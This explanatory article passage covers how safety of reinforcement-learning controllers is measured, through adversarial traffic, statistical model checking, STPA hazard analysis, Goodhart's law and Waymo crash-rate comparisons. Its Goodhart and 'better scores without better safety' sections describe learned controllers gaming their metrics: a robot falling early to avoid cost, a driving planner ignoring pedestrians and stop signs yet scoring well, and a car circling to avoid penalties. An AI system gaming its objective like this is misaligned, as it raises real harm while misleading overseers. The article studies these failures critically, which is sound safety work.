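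The search produces examples of failures but no failure rate. Many other sequences could also lead to a strike, so the probability of the one it found is at best a lower bound on the total probability of a strike. A search that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places, and the rule of three doesn't apply to it because its episodes are not independent samples from normal operation.

### Learned adversarial traffic

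In driving simulations, researchers can also train the other road users to cause crashes. The simulated cars receive a reward when the tested car collides, and learn to cut in, brake suddenly or block an escape route. This makes failures common, but a car that swerves into oncoming traffic will cause a crash whatever the tested controller does.

A reference driver can help separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. In a hypothetical test, adversarial cars cause 400 crashes in 1,000 scenarios. A planner that knows every car's future movements drives the same scenarios and avoids 100 of those crashes. At least 100 crashes were therefore avoidable in principle, though perhaps not for a driver without that knowledge. The 40% crash rate depends on the adversaries as much as on the controller, and it has no direct relation to the crash rate on the road.

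Testers can recover a rate with importance weights if they know how often real drivers make the same manoeuvres. If the adversary takes half of its opportunities to cut in and real drivers take one in 1,000, each cut-in multiplies the episode's weight by 0.002. Two in the same episode give a weight of 0.000004. As with the sepsis records, a few episodes can dominate the estimate. Comparing controllers is also difficult, because cars that learned to exploit Robot A's weaknesses may not expose Robot B's.

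### Statistical model checking

*Statistical model checking* estimates the probability that a system satisfies a precise property, such as reaching the goal without a crash. With a trained policy in control, the only remaining uncertainty in a Markov decision process is chance. Testers simulate many runs from a given starting state and count those that satisfy the property. A standard formula gives the number of runs that guarantees a margin of error ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

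n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the score to within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs. Estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes 1.84 million, so the method still needs a very large number of runs to measure very rare failures. Its main advantage is that testers can compare starting states and find the ones where a controller is weak.

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) applies the method to neural policies on Racetrack, a simplified driving task in which a car must reach a finish line without hitting a wall. The researchers mapped the probability of success from each cell of the track and found areas where a standard controller did very badly, which did not show up in its average reward. They then built the check into training, so that the program regularly tests one representative state from each region and trains more on the weak regions. This raised the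 probability of reaching the goal in critical areas.

Part of the original weakness came from the reward, which was 100 points for reaching the goal and −50 for a crash. A route with a 10% crash risk earns 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 points on average before discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a safe route is worth less than the risky one if it is at least 17 steps longer. The model checker instead directly measures the probability of reaching the goal. Making the crash penalty much larger did not work, because the car then learned to drive in circles.

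Like the verified safe rate, a map of success probabilities does not account for how often each situation occurs in use. Testing one representative state can also miss a dangerous state nearby. Retraining a controller to fix the failures found in testing produces a new controller, so the count of clean episodes starts again from zero.

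## Does a good safety score mean little harm?

If a robot has a safety score of 99%, a warehouse operator will probably conclude that it rarely hurts anyone. That conclusion depends on five premises:

- Coverage: every way in which the robot can do harm affects the score.
- Weighting: events that do more harm affect the score more.
- Representativeness: the test conditions match those in operation.
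- Sample size: the test included enough events to measure their rate.
- Optimisation: the score still reflects harm after developers have trained or selected controllers to do well on it.

The weighting premise is often false because designers set most weights by judgement, and some benchmarks penalise a light touch as heavily as a fatal impact. The sample-size premise is false for most research results, since even 1,000 deliveries without a strike are compatible with a true rate of three strikes per 1,000. Running more episodes of the same test would help with the sample-size premise but not with the other three.

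### Finding the ways a controller can do harm

A test log contains only the events that engineers chose to record, and they choose them by carrying out a *hazard analysis*. Older methods trace an accident back to a part that failed, such as a sensor or a valve. They work poorly when a neural network steers a drone into a tree while every part is working.

*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of what controls what. For each command in the diagram, they ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller:

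- does not give the command
- gives it when it shouldn't
- gives it too early or too late
- stops it too soon or continues it too long

They then look for the causes and write requirements to prevent them.

A learned controller has no such diagram, because a single network turns sensor readings into actions. In RL-STPA, Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the mission into phases. They train the network on the whole mission but test it on each phase separately, and ask the four questions about its behaviour in that phase. They also vary conditions such as wind, sensor noise and delay, and use the failures they find to change the training.

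Their forest drone had three phases: flying to the forest, avoiding obstacles and landing. The researchers used the questions to identify four unsafe behaviours during obstacle avoidance. The drone could fail to avoid a tree, avoid it too late, avoid it too weakly, or swerve when nothing was there and lose control. A collision count would include these behaviours only when they ended in a crash. When the researchers replaced the single tree with a cluster of three, still without wind, the success rate fell from 100% to 90%. They attributed the drop to the drone avoiding the trees too weakly.

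The researchers acknowledge that the method can't guarantee a complete list of hazards. They named injury to a person as a loss, but their three hazards were flying too close to an obstacle, missing the destination and failing to recover from an extreme manoeuvre. None of these covers a dropped package, which could injure someone.

The list also depends on who draws it up and what they consider. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to a reinforcement learning controller for insulin doses. The three analysts, two of them reinforcement learning experts, did not consider how patients or clinics would use the controller, because the technology was still at the research stage. Such an analysis can easily miss hazards that arise from everyday use.

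*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes SAFE-RL, a list of 17 questions covering readiness for real conditions, risk management and human control. Developers must support each answer with evidence. Three specialists tried it on their own projects, two with drones and one with small ground vehicles.

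One question is whether the system can detect situations unlike those in its training. The first drone developer described a measure of how far incoming sensor readings are from the training data. The second had no complete answer and assumed the drone would already have a detector. The question therefore exposed a gap, although the published table marks this answer with both a question mark and a tick. The paper contains no flight tests, so it doesn't show whether the questions made any drone safer.

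Some harms involve no collision. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) distinguishes road safety from "community safety", which concerns the riders and the people a driverless taxi passes. If a taxi drops someone off in a dangerous place at night, its crash rate stays the same. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also counts only crashes that involve contact with its own car, so it would leave out a cyclist who falls while swerving around one of its taxis. The comparison can still be fair because the human figures have the same gap, but both rates understate the harm.

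### When operation differs from the test

The drone's success rate depended heavily on the wind. The last column of this table shows an invented mix of weather for a year of deliveries.

| Wind speed | Success rate in 20 runs | Share of flights (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 25% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 20% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 10% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 5% |

The success rate for the year is 91.5% when each wind condition is weighted by its share of flights. The two windiest conditions make up 15% of flights but account for 88% of the failures. A developer who tested only in still air would report 100%.

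One way to make a test representative is to restrict operation to the conditions in the test. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy with obstacles like those in training and in winds of up to 4.5 m/s. Their evidence is weak because one failure in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 22%, and the drone had come closer than its minimum distance even in still air.

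The other way is to train for the missing conditions. The researchers planned 3 million extra time steps of training at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. Their slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), report that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. If each figure comes from 20 runs, successes rose from 11 to 19, an increase that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

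The improvement is therefore probably real, but it concerns the condition that the researchers had just added. It doesn't show how the drone would cope with rain or an unfamiliar kind of obstacle. The 55% condition is called "heavy wind" in the slides but medium in the paper. The slides also state that the drone kept its minimum distance in still air, while the paper states that it did not.

A driving system's score can depend heavily on whether it was trained in the town where it is tested. PlanT 2.0 learned to drive by imitating a rule-based driver in the CARLA simulator. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the test town from its training data, its normalised driving score fell from 28.6 to 13.4. Route completion fell much less, from 90.6% to 83.4%, so most of the drop came from additional infractions. Part of the drop may be due to less varied training data, because almost 40% of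 the examples came from that town.

The researchers then altered scenes to find out what the system had learned. When they moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the car still steered as if the site were in its own lane. When they removed the cones behind the warning sign, the car ignored the obstacle. It had apparently learned to react to the cones, which were always there in training. Repeated tests with the unaltered construction sites would not have revealed this.

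Moving from simulation to a real machine adds further differences, including sensor noise, imperfect motors and physical effects that the simulator leaves out. Agyei and colleagues transferred learned controllers to a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, and it flew stably despite these differences. This is encouraging, but stable flight does not measure harm, and they limit their conclusions to the machines and conditions they tested. The simulated delivery drone was also modelled on a Crazyflie, so a drone large enough to carry parcels might respond differently to the same wind.

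### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study a mathematical version. The *true reward* represents what the designers want, and the *proxy reward* is what they train the controller on. If the law holds, training on the proxy will at first increase the true reward too, but will reduce it after a certain point.

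Suppose a delivery robot has a limited amount of caution to divide between avoiding shelves (x) and avoiding people (y), where x + y is at most 1. Its safety score depends on the number of contacts, which are mostly with shelves, so caution raises the score by 3x + y. Hitting a person does more harm than hitting a shelf, so caution reduces harm by x + 3y.

| Stage of training | x | y | Gain in score | Reduction in harm |
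|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All caution in use | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

At first, training makes the robot more cautious towards both people and shelves, but mostly shelves, because that raises the score fastest. Once the robot has no more caution to add, it can raise its score only by shifting caution from people to shelves, so harm increases as the score improves.

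Karwowski and colleagues describe a controller by its *occupancy measure*, η, which lists how often the controller takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. The expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, as the score in the example is a weighted sum of x and y. They measure the difference between two rewards as an angle θ, which is zero if the rewards rank all controllers in the same order.

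Suppose training on the proxy has moved from controller A to controller B. The developer knows only that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. The researchers prove that B could be worse than A by the true reward exactly when

(J₁(B) − J₁(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin(θ) × ‖R₁‖

J₁ is the expected proxy return and ‖η_B − η_A‖ is how much behaviour changed, so the left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in behaviour. ‖R₁‖ is the size of the proxy reward, ignoring any part that no controller can influence. Training should stop when the left side falls below the right side.

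In the robot example, the angle is 53° and the threshold is 0.8 × 3.16 = 2.53. The first stage of training gains 3.16 per unit, so it should continue. The second gains only 1.41, so training should stop when all caution is in use, which is where harm is lowest. But if the developer wrongly believes the angle is at most 20°, the threshold is 1.08 and training continues while harm increases.

The result requires a limited number of states and actions and an upper limit on θ. The limit on θ is the harder condition to meet, because estimating it requires some knowledge of the true reward. In the researchers' experiments, the early-stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

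Without the rule, the true reward dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. These used small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated rewards. The effect is therefore common in such worlds, but the figure isn't an estimate of how often it affects robots. The drop was less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues cite two earlier results that are less reassuring. Skalse and colleagues (2022) showed that no useful proxy is guaranteed to be safe from exploitation by controllers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) showed that, under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy that leaves out some of the things that matter can lead to arbitrarily bad results. Optimisation therefore makes gaps in a score's coverage more dangerous, because a controller can increase an omitted harm without being penalised.

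### Better scores without better safety

Controllers can lower their measured cost or penalty without becoming safer. The hopping robot that fell over early had less time to accumulate costs, and cars in CARLA could raise their scores by stopping early. On the first version of the CARLA leaderboard, the original PlanT scored as well as the rule-based expert even though it ignored pedestrians and stop signs and drove unusually slowly. Gerstenecker and colleagues explain that this leaderboard did not penalise slow driving, that pedestrians hardly mattered at such speeds, and that cars could ignore stop signs completely. PlanT learned by imitation, but researchers who choose between designs by their scores can reward the same behaviour.

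Developers can guard against misleading scores by keeping some measures out of training and selection. The maker of the delivery robots could train them to avoid contacts and separately record impact speeds. If contacts became rarer but faster, the drop in contact rate would be misleading. This check works only while impact speed plays no part in training or selection. A developer who discards nine controllers because of their impact speeds and keeps the tenth has selected on that measure too. Both measures may also miss the same problem, for example if nobody in the simulator wears a reflective vest.

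Changing the test scenarios makes memorising them less useful, but testers can then compare old and new controllers only by rerunning the old ones on the new scenarios. New scenarios can also have the same gaps as the old ones. A new town in CARLA would not have revealed PlanT's dependence on cones if the town's construction sites had the same cones.

A third remedy is to use one cost for training and another for testing. Senczyszyn and colleagues did this when they tested obstacle avoidance with a separate penalty for flying too close:

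penalty = −5 × (d_min − d) / d_min

With a minimum distance d_min of 0.25 m, passing a tree at d = 0.20 m gives a penalty of −1. Using this test, the researchers found a problem that the success rate had not shown, so they added a penalty to the training reward for closeness to obstacles. That was a sensible correction, but it made distance from obstacles a training target, so distance could no longer serve as an independent check.

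### Crash records of driverless fleets

Injury counts from real operation are harder to exploit than a simulated score. Waymo's record up to June 2026 is the largest available for driverless cars. This table compares its crashes over 271.3 million miles with the number expected from human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
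| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury in a crash between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury in a rear-end crash | 88 | 169 | −48% |

Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end crashes, and other drivers may cause most of these. In a smaller sample of two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the car in front twice and were hit from behind 13 times.

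That sample comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the independent study that found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers. Waymo's cars are not a pure test of reinforcement learning, because they combine many software components and can get help from remote staff. But they show that a driverless system can cause far fewer injuries than human drivers in the places where it operates.

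### How the human baseline is built

The size of the reduction depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and then makes several adjustments.

It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average but usually only one from Waymo's fleet. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower figure would make their crash rate look almost twice as high as it is relative to human drivers.

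Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Finally, it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which are often busier and have more crashes.

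Teoh and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, addressed unreported crashes differently. Robotaxi companies have to report even tiny bumps, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 robotaxi crashes, 22% met this standard or possibly did. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of them over about 50 million miles, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate. The judgements were subjective, but the police were involved in 68% of the crashes judged reportable and only 16% of the rest.

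Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own human baseline but only 47% below the lower one. The second comparison is too harsh on Waymo, because its figure includes minor injuries that the police might never hear about. Waymo's rate is still below both baselines, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

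### Objections to the comparison

About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Of the crashes with people in the Waymo car, 45% involved a known or possible injury, compared with 19% when the car was empty. If crashes with empty cars had involved injuries as often as those with occupied cars, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74% instead of 81%. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including people outside its cars, and that airbag deployments fell by a similar amount. Empty cars therefore explain only a small part of the reduction.

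Another objection is that the human average is a low standard, because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a driverless car safe. Waymo argues that the average is the right comparison for measuring how its cars affect current road safety. It also cites an insurance study of 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in the newest cars.

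The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* responds to critics who distrust Waymo's own data. It says that Waymo has to report every serious incident and that anyone can download the data. Reviewers at the publication Understanding AI have occasionally found errors in Waymo's reports, which suggests that they check them closely. The mileage data are weaker evidence, because companies publish them voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, so their results don't apply to Waymo's competitors.

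Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. A report by Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have serious crashes at a higher rate than New York's for-hire drivers, but Miller (2026) rejects this claim. Since Waymo has 95% fewer such crashes than average drivers in its cities, New York's for-hire drivers would have to be about 20 times as safe as those average drivers to match it. The claim is hard to believe unless the two sides define serious crashes differently.

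Cheap robotaxis could also add traffic. Waymo replies that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, but this understates its case. Because its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than 5.5 times the miles they replace before they caused more injury crashes than human drivers would have.

A lower crash rate supports the use of driverless cars, but it doesn't settle whether a company should be free to test them on people who never agreed to take part. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes the argument that a drug company can't avoid the rules for clinical trials by pointing out that patients would have died anyway.

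### Do simulated scores predict crashes?

Waymo's crash record doesn't validate any particular safety score. The published crash comparison pools all software releases and gives no simulated score for any of them, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether releases with better scores had fewer crashes.

At the current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, such a study would need each of two releases to drive about 530 million miles, almost twice the fleet's total so far, for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. If one release halved the rate, about 70 million miles each would be enough. Minor contacts are more common, but a score that predicts them may not predict injuries. In 41% of Waymo's reported single-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle crashes, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

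Researchers can also replay real crashes in a simulator. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method links simulation to real deaths, but it can't reveal crashes that the software would have and a human would avoid, because it only replays crashes that humans had.

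### Safety cases

The main alternative to a single score is a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. In a safety case for Robot A, the manufacturer might claim that the robot can work in one warehouse with an acceptable risk of injury. A hazard analysis would support the claim that the tests cover the important harms, and crash tests would show how badly a strike at 1.5 m/s injures people. A survey of the aisles and the workers' clothing would show whether the tests resemble the site. The manufacturer would also need enough hours of operation and a measure it had not used in training. A high delivery rate could not make up for a missing survey.

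Waymo relies on a safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough to release. The main goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The company groups the possible hazards, sets criteria for each group and evaluates every new version of the system before release. The crash record later provides a check on whether this process works.

Dearstyne and colleagues warn that traditional safety cases may reinforce bias, because the people who write them start with the claim that the system is safe and gather support for it. SAFE-RL uses questions instead of claims for this reason, but people can also answer questions without support, as the drone developer did by assuming that a detector existed.

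Safety cases have other weaknesses. The developer usually writes the argument and controls most of the evidence. Safety cases have no common scale, so a buyer cannot easily rank them. An argument with many necessary claims can be weaker than it looks. If five independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. Retraining the controller may invalidate several claims at once.

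Developers can reduce the bias by stating in advance which results would disprove a claim. The maker of Robot A could commit to withdrawing the robot if it ever strikes a person at more than 1 m/s, and could let someone outside the company review the incident log.
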